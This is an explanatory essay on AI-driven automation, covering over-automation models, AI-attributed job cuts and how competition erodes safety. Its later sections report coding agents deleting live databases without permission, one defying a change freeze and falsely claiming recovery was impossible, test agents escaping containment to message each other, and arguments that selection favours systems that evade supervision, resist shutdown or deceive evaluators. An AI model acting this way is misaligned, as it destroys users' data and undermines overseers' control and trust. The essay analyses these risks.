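The tax would also be hard to administer. A tax office can demand payroll records and AI bills, and it can see when a retailer replaces 50 clerks, but it would find it harder to count the tasks automated by a new retailer that never employed any clerks. If only one country introduced the tax, firms might move the work abroad, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest coordinating with other countries or charging for automated work at the border, as some countries do for carbon emissions.

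### Whether the lost spending comes back

The example assumes that seven firms sell half of everything workers buy, so it describes a large part of the economy rather than one industry. If workers spent 2% of their income on the firms' products, the firms would automate 69.8% of tasks, while 68.6% would be best for them as a group. Nearly all the lost spending would then come out of other industries' sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of a single industry therefore understates the problem. This would be true if the money disappeared from the economy, but it may have moved to other parts of it.

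Capital Economics, a consultancy, argues that if AI makes go-betweens such as travel agencies unnecessary, the agencies lose income, but their customers save the same amount in fees and can spend it on something else. Customers whose income comes from outside the industry also gain in the layoff model, because its firms still sell everything they make, at lower prices. The calculation omits this gain because it counts only the firms' profits and their workers' incomes.

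Others reject the idea of a shortage of demand. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that rapid progress would create new products attractive enough to keep people spending. Such products would sustain spending only if the people who want them have money. Fortune (2026) reports that David George, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the "AI job apocalypse" a "complete fantasy" based on an old error in economics. His firm invests in AI companies, which is a reason to give its view of their effects somewhat less weight.

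Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that business owners don't spend extra income on the goods that laid-off workers used to buy, and that a maker of cheap clothing can't quickly switch to luxury goods. This is a good reason to expect trouble for the clothing maker, but it doesn't show that the economy as a whole loses, because someone else sells the luxury goods.

How far firms over-automate depends heavily on how quickly workers recover their income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 1993 study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan as evidence that losses are large and persistent. In that study, long-serving workers who left struggling firms were still losing about 25% of their earnings years later, having lost more at first. If workers recover 75% of their pay, *l* is only 0.125, and the firms automate 68% of tasks when 57.5% would suit them best, a gap of about 11 points instead of 30. The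 illustrative numbers are therefore pessimistic for the long run, though perhaps not for the first year after a layoff.

AI could make recovery from a recession slower than in the past. In a discussion on 12 November, reported in IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*, the economist Jason Furman said he feared that firms would lay off staff in a recession and never rehire them. He did not estimate how likely this was.

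The basic model also keeps wages fixed. In practice, laid-off clerks look for other work, which may push wages down and make workers cheaper to employ. Suppose the wage falls from 1 to 0.80. The saving from automation then falls to 0.50 and *l* to 0.28. Each firm automates 46% of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 22%, so the gap narrows to 24 points. The gap closes if the wage falls to 0.30, the cost of the AI, because automation then saves nothing. At that wage, workers would keep their jobs but earn 70% less.

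### The interest-rate objection

Macroeconomists have a deeper objection, which is that total spending recovers after automation moves income from workers to owners. Owners save more of their income than workers do, so the savings available to lend increase. Interest rates fall, and other people borrow to build houses or buy equipment. Different firms receive this spending, but an automation tax would have no lost demand to correct.

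Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept this for an economy without frictions. They reply that the loss is real when interest rates are already too close to zero to fall far enough, or when laid-off workers can't borrow to get through the bad years.

Interest rates don't seem to be a barrier in the United States now. MacDonell, an economist quoted by Finviz, says that the country is short of supply rather than demand, and that the Federal Reserve can still cut rates if it needs to. That could change in a recession. The Federal Reserve cut rates almost to zero in 2008 and again in 2020, and Furman expects firms to make their AI layoffs permanent during a recession.

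Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026), in *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, model an economy where AI affects one part more than another and wages don't easily fall. In their model, AI causes unemployment in the short run unless the central bank supports spending. But even a central bank with room to cut interest rates can't direct the help to the industries that are losing jobs, because lower rates encourage spending everywhere.

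A moderate position seems best supported. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas worked through several models and concluded that AI probably won't shrink the economy, because the conditions required are too extreme. But he thinks lost wages could reduce demand enough to keep growth near the low end of current forecasts. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They suggest looking for industries where profits fall while many firms are replacing staff, since a technology that cuts costs should normally raise profits.

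Whether the tax helps the firms depends on whether the lost spending comes back by itself. In the worked example, if it doesn't, a tax of 0.30 raises the firms' joint profit by 0.045 per task, provided they get the revenue back. If it does, *l* is zero and the firms were right to automate 70% of tasks. The same tax would then cut automation to 40% and cost them 0.045 per task. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, a government would need to think the spending is probably lost for good before charging the full tax. A smaller tax is less risky because the first part of it does the most good. Half the tax would capture three-quarters of the gain if the model is right, and do only a quarter of the damage if it is wrong.

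### When automation is too slow

In the same model, firms can also automate too little. Suppose laid-off workers quickly find jobs that pay 20% more than their old ones. Each automated task then adds 0.10 to the firms' combined sales, but the firm that automates gets only a seventh of this. Each firm therefore automates 71% of its tasks, when 80% would be best for all seven. A subsidy of about 0.09 per automated task would correct this.

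Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas mention data centres and energy projects as possible sources of better-paid work. They consider this outcome less likely, given how much displaced workers lost in the past. A refund clerk also can't retrain as an electrician in a month, even if the data centre job pays well.

Firms may also be slow to automate for reasons outside the model. The first retailer to automate refunds pays for its mistakes, and its rivals can learn from them for free, so each retailer might reasonably wait for another to go first.

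### Workers who cannot borrow

In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), Beraja and Zorzi also conclude that firms automate too much, but their argument rests on harm to workers rather than lost sales. Suppose a retailer automates a clerk's job, and she needs two years to find another that pays as well. If she could borrow against her future wages, she could spread the loss over the rest of her career. Banks rarely make such loans, so she has to cut her spending sharply at once and may fall behind on her rent. When the retailer decides whether to automate, it counts the wages it will save but not this hardship.

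The two models differ most clearly in a market with only one firm. In the layoff model, that firm bears the whole loss of sales, so it automates the right amount for its own profit. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, it still automates too much, because the hardship falls on the workers however many competitors the firm has. When firms do compete, a government that cared only about company profits would have a reason to slow automation in the layoff model, while in Beraja and Zorzi's model the reason to slow it is the workers' welfare.

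The interest-rate objection is weaker against Beraja and Zorzi's argument. A lower interest rate may restore total spending, but it doesn't help a clerk who can't get a loan. Their argument also supports other remedies, such as better unemployment insurance, which would relieve the hardship directly. They consider taxing automation because governments can't fully provide that help. In their model, slowing automation gives workers time to move to other jobs.

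### Firms that automate badly

Firms that replace people can also lose ground to competitors. In *The firms racing to replace people with AI will be the first to fall*, De Neve argues that such firms save money in the short term but lock themselves into what they already do, since AI is good at repeating existing patterns. He says their remaining staff feel insecure and put in less effort. Firms that cut junior jobs also run short of future managers, a shortage he expects to appear within three or four years. He recommends using AI to help staff do more and better work instead.

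These costs are plausible, though De Neve gives no figures for their effect on profits. A manager who expected them would subtract them from the saving. If they came to 0.20 per task in the worked example, *s* would fall from 0.70 to 0.50, and each firm would automate 45% of its tasks instead of 65%. The joint optimum would also fall, from 35% to 15%, so each firm's own interest would still lead it to automate 30 points more than is best for the firms together.

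A manager who overlooked the hidden costs would automate 65% and hurt both the firm and its rivals. Competition might eventually correct this, but the savings arrive in the first year and the shortage of managers doesn't appear until the fourth. By then, a careful rival with higher prices may have lost too many customers to benefit.

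## How far firms have replaced workers by late 2026

Few firms publish records of which tasks their AI systems have taken over from people. Most estimates of how far replacement has gone therefore start with employers' announcements.

### Job cuts that employers attribute to AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US company that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the most widely quoted count of job cuts attributed to AI. Its *2025 Year-End Challenger Report* lists 54,836 planned cuts in 2025 for which employers cited AI. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, puts the total for the first eleven months of 2026 at 142,393, or 21% of all announced cuts.

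Total announced job cuts fell over the same period to 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*), though more than half of that fall came from government, where 2025 had been a year of mass federal layoffs. AI was the most common reason employers gave each month from March to July. By November, economic conditions had overtaken AI for the year to date, accounting for 155,638 cuts, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German investors' report.

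These numbers are small for a country with about 160 million jobs. Mint's *Corporate-speak is masking the impact of AI on job losses* (2026) cites official data showing that US employers lay off about 1% of all workers each month, or roughly 1.6 million people. Cuts attributed to AI averaged about 13,000 a month, so even if every one became a real layoff, they would make up less than 1% of all layoffs.

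Many of the announced job cuts may not become layoffs. CME Group (2026) explains that the count is based on company announcements and the mass-layoff notices firms file with state labour departments. A "cut" can be a vacancy the firm decides not to fill, a post eliminated when somebody leaves, or a plan the firm later drops. Some plans also take years to carry out. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that compiles the count, told Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026) that Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate had "alluded to" AI without necessarily blaming it outright.

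A few large announcements also dominate the count. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Американцы потеряли больше 200 тысяч рабочих мест из-за внедрения ИИ* (2026) gives monthly figures of 38,579 in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. May and November together account for 42% of the year's total. Software's ability to replace people can't have changed that much in a few months, so the swings mostly reflect which large companies happened to make announcements.

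Counts of AI job cuts also depend on who decides which cuts to attribute to AI, and how. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* for July 2026 describes two cases. Visa said AI would reshape work as it cut 7% of its staff, and Challenger recorded those cuts under AI. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts after buying new software. The nurses' union said AI had replaced the nurses, the hospital called that misleading, and Challenger recorded the cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)". It had put 20,219 cuts in that category in 2025.

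The count misses some job losses, because small layoffs don't trigger a legal notice and many firms shrink without laying anyone off. Wells Fargo's headcount fell by about 8% in a year, after its chief executive said the bank would "use attrition as our friend", meaning it would leave posts empty when people quit.

New York's mass-layoff notices provide a rough check on the announced figures. Since 2025, the state has asked employers filing these notices to disclose whether AI is a reason for the layoffs, and Giella reports that none has cited it. An employment lawyer she interviewed blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts. That may explain some of the missing disclosures, but a false statement in an official filing is riskier than an optimistic one to shareholders, so their absence is a good reason to discount the announced figures.

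### Why firms might name AI anyway

A firm that cites AI when it lays off workers may mean that software now does their work, that it expects software to do it later, or that it needs the money to buy AI. iG's *Demissões na conta da IA* (2026), a Brazilian column, distinguishes these situations. If the hypothetical retailer laid off ten refund clerks to pay for an AI system in its marketing department, its announcement would mention AI even though no software had taken over the clerks' work.

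Some firms have cut jobs to fund AI spending. The software company Atlassian said that cutting 1,600 jobs would "self-fund further investment in AI". CBS News' *AI job cuts are rising* (2026) reports that Meta laid off 8,000 people as it moved investment towards AI. One of those laid off, a product designer, didn't believe AI had directly replaced his role.

Other firms hired too many people during the pandemic and would probably have cut jobs anyway. Blaming AI sounds better than admitting to overhiring or weak sales. In a December 2025 survey of 1,000 US hiring managers, cited by iG, 59% said they emphasise AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it is viewed more favourably than financial trouble. The survey doesn't show how many of those explanations were false.

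Investors haven't reliably rewarded companies for attributing job cuts to AI. The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026), an article from the Financial Times, reports that fewer than half of such announcements in the past year raised the company's share price the next day. Over the following 30 trading days, the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the technology-heavy Nasdaq index. Many were software firms whose shares investors were already selling, so the announcements may not have caused the poor performance. Naming AI can also put off staff and job applicants. Some companies therefore probably exaggerate AI's role while others hide it, and nobody knows which error is larger.

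### Block

In February 2026 Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, said it would shrink from more than 10,000 people to fewer than 6,000. Jack Dorsey, who runs it, told shareholders that a much smaller team could do more work, and do it better, with the AI tools Block was building. One of those tools, an agent called Goose, writes code and carries out tasks on employees' computers.

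Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019, before the pandemic, and was still about 50% larger than that after the layoffs, so over-hiring could explain the cut at least as well as AI. Its share price rose sharply on the news. According to iG, Block didn't say in its announcement which tasks of the eliminated jobs AI had already taken over. The announcement also came too early to show what happened to the quality of the work after the layoffs.

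### Klarna

The Swedish payments company Klarna is the best-known case of a firm that changed its mind. In February 2024 it said an AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, equivalent to the work of 700 agents. It said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and had their problems solved in under two minutes instead of eleven. Klarna did not lay off 700 people at that point. Outside companies employed many of its support agents, and its own workforce shrank from about 5,500 at the end of 2022 to 3,400 two years later, largely because it stopped replacing people who left.

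In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing so heavily on cost had lowered quality. The company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. That September he told Reuters that the strategy had overemphasised cost-cutting and needed correcting.

This doesn't prove that replacing support staff failed, though people often cite it as proof. Klarna kept the assistant, and in late 2025 it said the system was doing the work of 853 agents. The company had automated most of the simple conversations and then found that it needed more people for the rest. Its original satisfaction figures were averages across all customers, so they could look good even if people with difficult problems got worse service.

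### Salesforce

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, shows the clearest link between an AI system and particular job cuts. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 because it needed fewer people. Its AI agents answer customers' questions and pass the harder ones to a person. Benioff said the agents handled about half of the conversations and received about the same customer ratings as people did. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected employees into other jobs, so not all of the roughly 4,000 cuts were layoffs.

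Salesforce sells these agents to other companies, so it has a strong reason to describe its own experience favourably. *The Information* reported in December 2025 that Salesforce executives had become less confident in language models and were adding fixed rules to the product. One customer, the home-security company Vivint, had told its agents to send a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but they sometimes didn't. Vivint then added a rule that sends the survey automatically. This suggests that the agents needed more integration work than the headline implied, though it doesn't show that Salesforce's own support got worse.

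### Barclays

On 22 October 2026 Barclays said it would cut about 5,000 jobs, roughly 5% of its staff, by the end of the year. The Straits Times headlined its report *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-fuelled push to lower costs* (2026). But according to LBC's *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs this year* (2026), the bank's chief executive, C.S. Venkatakrishnan, said that modernising its platforms and simplifying its processes was "driving the bulk of the efficiency gains", and called AI "the icing on the cake".

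About 60% of the cuts are in support functions, including software development. Barclays was also under pressure over costs after reporting disappointingly high expenses for the first half of the year. IBTimes UK's *Barclays CEO Calls AI 'The Icing on the Cake'* (2026) reports that better technology for customers had reduced call-centre volumes by 10% in a year, and that staff per branch had also fallen by about 10%. Calls could have fallen because customers now solve their problems in the app or because some have given up trying to reach anyone. The bank would need to publish figures on complaints or repeat contacts to show which.

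The evidence that software has actually replaced workers is strongest in customer support, because Klarna and Salesforce could both count the conversations it finished without a person. Block and Barclays gave no comparable figure for the office and engineering jobs they cut.

### Fewer layoffs, but less hiring

US unemployment claims do not suggest that AI is already causing mass layoffs. Marketplace reports that new claims fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since 1969. Thanksgiving pushed the figure down a little, but claims had been falling all year, and unemployment was 4%. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director (*AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026) that her firm did not see workers being replaced "en masse" in the data.

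But a firm can cut jobs without adding to those claims by not replacing workers who quit. About 2.1% of US workers quit each month, so a company with average turnover that replaced none of them would shrink by about 22% in a year. Low layoffs are therefore good evidence against a wave of sudden dismissals, but weak evidence against slower replacement.

Of the service firms that use AI, 4% had laid off workers because of it in the previous six months, up from 1% a year earlier, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey reported in the Swedish business outlet Realtid's *Här slår AI mot jobben* (2026). About 15% had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have, and 34% were retraining staff. These are shares of firms, so they don't measure how many jobs were involved.

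Goldman Sachs estimated in the spring that AI had reduced US job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by a tenth of a percentage point. Daniel Keum of Columbia Business School told CBS News that most of the effect came from hiring fewer junior workers. People who would have got those jobs aren't counted in layoffs, and many can't claim unemployment benefits because they haven't worked long enough.

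The Irish Times cites research finding that the companies using AI most intensively hired 10% more workers than before they adopted it. As with the French and Spanish manufacturers that bought robots, these may be well-run firms that would have grown anyway, and their competitors may have lost jobs.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence on junior hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen. They used records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could do, then followed employment in each by age. They also compared occupations within the same firm in the same month, to remove the effect of a firm cutting back everywhere because its sales fell.

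Brynjolfsson and colleagues first found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them. In their August 2026 update, the researchers put the gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

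The 19% is a relative figure, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment fell by 10% in exposed jobs and grew by 11% in the others, the gap would be 19%. Some of the people missing from exposed jobs may be working in less exposed ones.

Remote work, rather than AI, could explain part of the gap. People can do many exposed jobs from home, and beginners learn less when nobody experienced sits nearby. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais found that software engineers at one large company received 22% more feedback on their code when all their teammates worked in the same building, an advantage that largely disappeared when the offices closed in 2020. An employer that can't train beginners well remotely has a reason to hire experienced people instead.

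Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) still found the decline after leaving out occupations that people can do remotely, so remote work is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the exposed jobs that remain, such as bank teller, are very different from programming, so remote work may still account for some of the fall among young programmers. The timing is also a problem for the AI explanation, because US job advertisements for software developers began falling in mid-2022, as interest rates rose, and ChatGPT did not appear until that November.

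*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) comes closer to observing what adopting firms do. It uses résumés and job advertisements from 285,000 US firms, and counts a firm as an adopter if it advertised for someone to build AI into its operations. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall came from slower hiring rather than more people leaving. Firms that advertise for such staff may differ from others in ways that also affect junior hiring, so the study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Still, its results agree with the payroll data and the New York survey, which also place the effect on people trying to get hired.

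### Wide use and little measured profit

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary, largely because surveys use different questions and cover different firms. The US Census Bureau's survey put the share at 22% in the summer of 2026, up from 18% eight months earlier on the same question. A narrower measure, which counted only use in producing goods and services, put it at about 10% in the spring. In the New York survey, 61% of service firms used AI. The Census figure gives a five-person plumbing company the same weight as a bank, and most US firms are very small, so it understates the share of workers whose employers use AI.

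AI use within firms is often limited. In the New York survey, 17% of employees used AI at the median service firm, and only about 15% of service firms had devoted substantial resources to introducing it.

Large companies have moved further towards autonomous systems. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. These are managers' own reports, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI.

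AI can save firms money even when profits stay flat, because competition can pass the savings on to customers, as it did with the two retailers. Profits may also lag behind adoption while firms are still paying to set up their systems. A better sign of large-scale replacement would be faster growth in output per worker across the economy. Oxford Economics looked for this in January and found no acceleration, according to The Irish Times.

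In software development, a large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30% and downloads did not rise to match. Part of the gap may be extra code that nobody needed, but most of it could come from the other work that software requires, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval.

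A simple calculation shows how. Suppose coding takes up a share *c* of the work behind a release, AI makes it *m* times faster, and everything else takes as long as before. The number of releases a team can complete is then multiplied by

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*m*).

A 180% rise in coding means *m* = 2.8. If *c* is 36%, releases rise by 30%, as the study found. Demirer and colleagues did not measure *c* this way, so the 36% shows only that the two findings are consistent. With the same *c*, a system that wrote code instantly would raise releases by only 56%.

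### What slows replacement

The same arithmetic limits how many jobs a firm can cut. If clerks spend a third of their day on tasks that the AI system can't do, the office still needs at least a third of its clerks, however good the software becomes at the rest. Somebody must also be available when those tasks come up, so a small office with one clerk can use the time saved only by giving the clerk other work or combining the post with another.

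Old computer systems delay the replacement of workers in firms where the AI is good enough. Venkatakrishnan said Barclays had been applying AI where its infrastructure was already modern, because a bank has to rebuild its systems before it can benefit. Magrini thinks many projects fail earlier, because managers ask what they can automate before identifying a problem worth solving.

Customers can slow replacement by refusing to deal with software, as Klarna learned. Their influence depends on whether they can leave. Firms may meet less resistance when they automate internal services, because an employee can't choose another personnel department the way a shopper can choose another payment service.

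Employees can object too. The nurses' union at Montefiore filed a grievance over the 12 posts, and the new contract requires the hospital to meet with the union if the software uses AI. Agreements like this give workers a chance to bargain but don't necessarily save their jobs.

Layoff laws in the US and Britain delay the replacement of workers by weeks. US employers generally have to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and British employers must consult for 45 days before dismissing 100 or more people. California has a stricter rule for health insurers. Since January 2025, only a doctor or another qualified clinician can decide to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Insurers there can use AI to prepare the file, but they must still pay someone qualified to decide.

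## What competitive pressure does to safety

A firm that has handed work to an AI system can save more by spending less on safety. It can test the system for fewer weeks, give it freer access to company software, buy the same model as its rivals, and lay off the last people who could do the work by hand. The firm saves money immediately, but the harm may not appear for years, or may fall on somebody else.

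### Shorter testing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that faults in the untested refund system would cost the retailer $400,000 on average, and that each week of testing halves the remaining loss. The first week prevents $200,000 of losses, the second $100,000, and so on. Each week also delays the system's savings of $800,000 a year, which costs the retailer about $15,000. The retailer should test for four weeks, because a fifth week would prevent only $12,500 of losses.

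Then a rival starts offering instant refunds, which costs the retailer $45,000 a week in profit until it offers them too. Another week of testing now costs $60,000, but a third week would prevent only $50,000 of losses, so the retailer stops after two. The remaining faults will cost it $100,000 on average instead of $25,000.

The $45,000 that one shop loses goes to the other, so it isn't a loss to the two together. If both had tested for four weeks, neither would have lost customers to the other. If the faults also harm customers as much as they harm the shops, even a fifth week would be worth its cost.

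Firms rarely publish how long they test, so there is little direct evidence that competition shortens testing. In the best-known report, from April 2025, the *Financial Times* said that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, which could shorten the work without weakening it. But automated tests can't find problems that nobody has thought of, and one person who tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months.

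Rapid progress can also make a thorough test out of date. Anthropic (2026) supported a laboratory trial of whether its models help people with dangerous biology, and reports that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. But testing less often can allow more thorough tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) says the company lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter one had pushed staff to test frequently rather than thoroughly.

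### Wider permissions for agents

An agent with access only to what its task requires will stop whenever it needs something else, and a person has to help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this takes 50 minutes a day of an engineer's time at $100 an hour, or about $21,000 a year. A firm can avoid that cost by giving the agent access to everything. If the worst accident this could cause would cost $500,000, limiting access saves money only if it prevents more than one such accident every 24 years. A small firm in a hurry will probably give the agent full access.

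On 24 April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its live customer database in nine seconds. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* quotes the account that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted. Crane was using a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, for routine work in a test environment. When the agent ran into a login problem, it tried to fix it without asking. It sent one command to Railway, which hosted the data, and the command deleted the live database and the backups stored with it.

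Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, gives the same explanation of how this happened. The agent found a long-lived access token on a developer's machine. Such a token is a stored key that lets software act for a customer, and this one covered the customer's whole account (Railway, 2026). Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion command sent by software took effect immediately. Railway recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to such commands.

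Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Language models compose such explanations afterwards, so this one is weak evidence of what caused the action. The token and the missing delay explain the damage well enough without it.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Crane wanted the deletion to warn other companies racing to give agents real-world tools. Haste may have played a part, but neither account shows that a competitor's behaviour led PocketOS to leave the token within reach. Competition didn't force Railway to do without the delay either. Like the safeguard missing at Knight Capital, the delay costs very little, and it barely slows Railway's customers.

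A similar case a year earlier involved an instruction that the software didn't enforce. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was testing an agent made by Replit. He had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted his live database. Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts, reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin later restored the data, although the agent had written that this was impossible. Replit then began separating its customers' test databases from their live ones, so that an agent working on one couldn't reach the other.

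Technical limits can fail too. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says it had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of its training environments, yet the agents found ways to exchange messages. These agents hadn't replaced any workers, but the containment failure gives businesses a reason not to assume that an agent will stay within its intended access.

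### When many firms rely on the same model

Suppose that 100 retailers each have a 1% chance per year of a serious failure in their refund systems. On average, one of them fails each year. The average doesn't depend on whether the retailers use the same model, but the worst year does:

| Invented case | Average failures a year | Chance that nobody fails | Chance that at least ten fail | Average harm |
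|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each retailer fails independently | 1 | 37% | Less than 1 in 10 million | 2 |
| Ten models, each shared by ten retailers | 1 | 90% | 10% | 11 |
| One model shared by all 100 | 1 | 99% | 1%, and then all 100 fail | 100 |

The last column assumes that harm grows with the square of the number of failures, so ten failures in one year do 100 times as much harm as one. The column equals the variance of the number of failures plus the square of their average. Harm might grow this way because customers of a single broken shop can buy elsewhere and engineers who know the software are free to help, whereas customers have no alternative if every shop breaks at once.

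The supplier of a shared model can afford more testing than 100 retailers could separately, and can repair a fault for all of them at once. If better testing cut the chance of failure to 0.2%, failures would fall to an average of one every five years. The average harm would fall from 100 to 20, still ten times the figure for independent failures.

Each retailer has little reason to consider this risk. If the most popular model is also the best and cheapest, it makes sense for every retailer to choose it, and the extra danger each one creates by doing so falls mainly on the others.

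Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects AI systems to remain varied, partly because variety makes a population of systems more resilient by stopping errors from spreading. But a benefit to the population doesn't give any one firm a reason to buy the less popular model. Hendrycks himself argues later that evolution doesn't work for the good of the species. His better reason is that firms have different needs and will adapt models to them, though many of the adapted models may still share an underlying model and its faults.

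The clearest example of a shared failure so far comes from ordinary software. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many at airlines, banks and hospitals. Few of these organisations had made the same mistake themselves, but their computers failed together because they had bought the same product.

Using different suppliers may help less than the table suggests. In 2025 Kim, Garg and colleagues compared over 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong on one set of questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Such agreement on test questions makes it likely that ten refund systems would misjudge some of the same honest customers, though it doesn't show that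 two systems would break down on the same day.

### Losing the people who could take the work back

If the refund system fails for a month, people have to decide roughly 17,000 claims. The retailer could keep enough clerks to handle a quarter of its claims and have them train others in an emergency. At $5 a claim, this would cost $250,000 a year and save $20,000 in computing costs. If a month-long failure happens once in ten years, the clerks would have to prevent about $2.3 million in losses each time to be worth keeping. A refund office is unlikely to lose that much, so the retailer lets the clerks go and plans to hire temporary staff if the system fails.

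That plan works if only one retailer's model fails. If 100 retailers rely on the same model and it fails, they will all look for temporary clerks in the same week. The industry may therefore need a safety measure that each firm can reasonably do without.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and workers stop paying for training as soon as they expect AI to take over a task. This could leave a shortage of skilled people even if the AI disappoints. The fall in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI fits this argument, though it has other possible explanations.

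Losing a skill matters more when few people have it. Klarna could recruit people for customer support after relying too heavily on its AI assistant, because many people can do that work. A bank would have more trouble replacing the last engineers who understand its old payment system. The remaining staff may also be out of practice or no longer used to checking the AI system's decisions closely.

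### Selection for systems that need little supervision

Hendrycks argues that these pressures will shape AI systems as well as the firms that use them. He starts from three conditions for natural selection, which also apply outside biology: systems must differ from one another, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, because developers build many versions, reuse the ones that work, and lose customers when a version works poorly.

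The Price equation describes how fast selection works. If each copy resembles its original exactly, the average of a trait *z* changes in each generation by

Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*,

where *w* is the number of copies a system leaves in the next generation, *w̄* is the average of *w*, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when systems with more of the trait spread faster. Suppose half of all systems act without asking for approval (*z* = 1) and the other half ask (*z* = 0). If the first kind leaves 1.1 copies for every one of the second, the covariance is 0.025 and the average is 1.05, so the share that acts without approval rises from 50% to 52.4%. After 20 generations it is 87%.

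Hendrycks argues that firms will choose AI systems that need little supervision because they are cheaper and faster. In his scenario, staff check a system's output carefully at first, then stop after months of finding nothing to correct. Firms also gain from looser limits, because a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more ways to make money than one told not to break it. Systems that are hard to switch off also last longer. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish because they help a system spread at people's expense, whether or not the system has intentions.

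He also cites the history of AI. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later programs learned to play better on their own, but nobody can easily explain their moves. This history shows that developers gave up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that rivalry alone erodes safety, because even a developer who put safety first couldn't have used the older methods to do most of what language models do.

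The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich object that market competition among AI systems looks more like breeding than natural selection. People choose which systems to copy and can choose obedient ones, as they did with dogs. A retailer has no reason to buy a refund system that lies to it or resists being switched off. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous, but they deny that market competition by itself will produce selfish systems.

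Hendrycks's partial answer is that buyers can choose only by what they see. Developers train models on human approval, so a model can do well by giving wrong answers that people believe are correct. In a small example from the freelance tests, an attractive picture of a bathroom hid a misshapen 3D model. A buyer may also see a harm and accept it because it falls on someone else. For example, a landlord might accept a system that wrongly keeps tenants' deposits.

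Hendrycks's argument is therefore convincing about systems that need little supervision and about harms that their owners don't notice or don't pay for, but less so about systems that seek power. Software can become hard to remove because a firm has built its work around it, as many firms have found with old accounting systems. Concluding that a system will try to stay in control requires further assumptions about how future AI will behave. Hendrycks also accepts that enough coordination between companies and countries could prevent the process.

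### Institutions that no longer need people's work

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming that any AI system seeks power. They ask what would happen to companies and governments that no longer depended on people.

One argument starts from the claim that economies and states serve people fairly well at present, but not automatically. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also simply by being needed. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. A company has to offer terms that workers will accept, and a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive.

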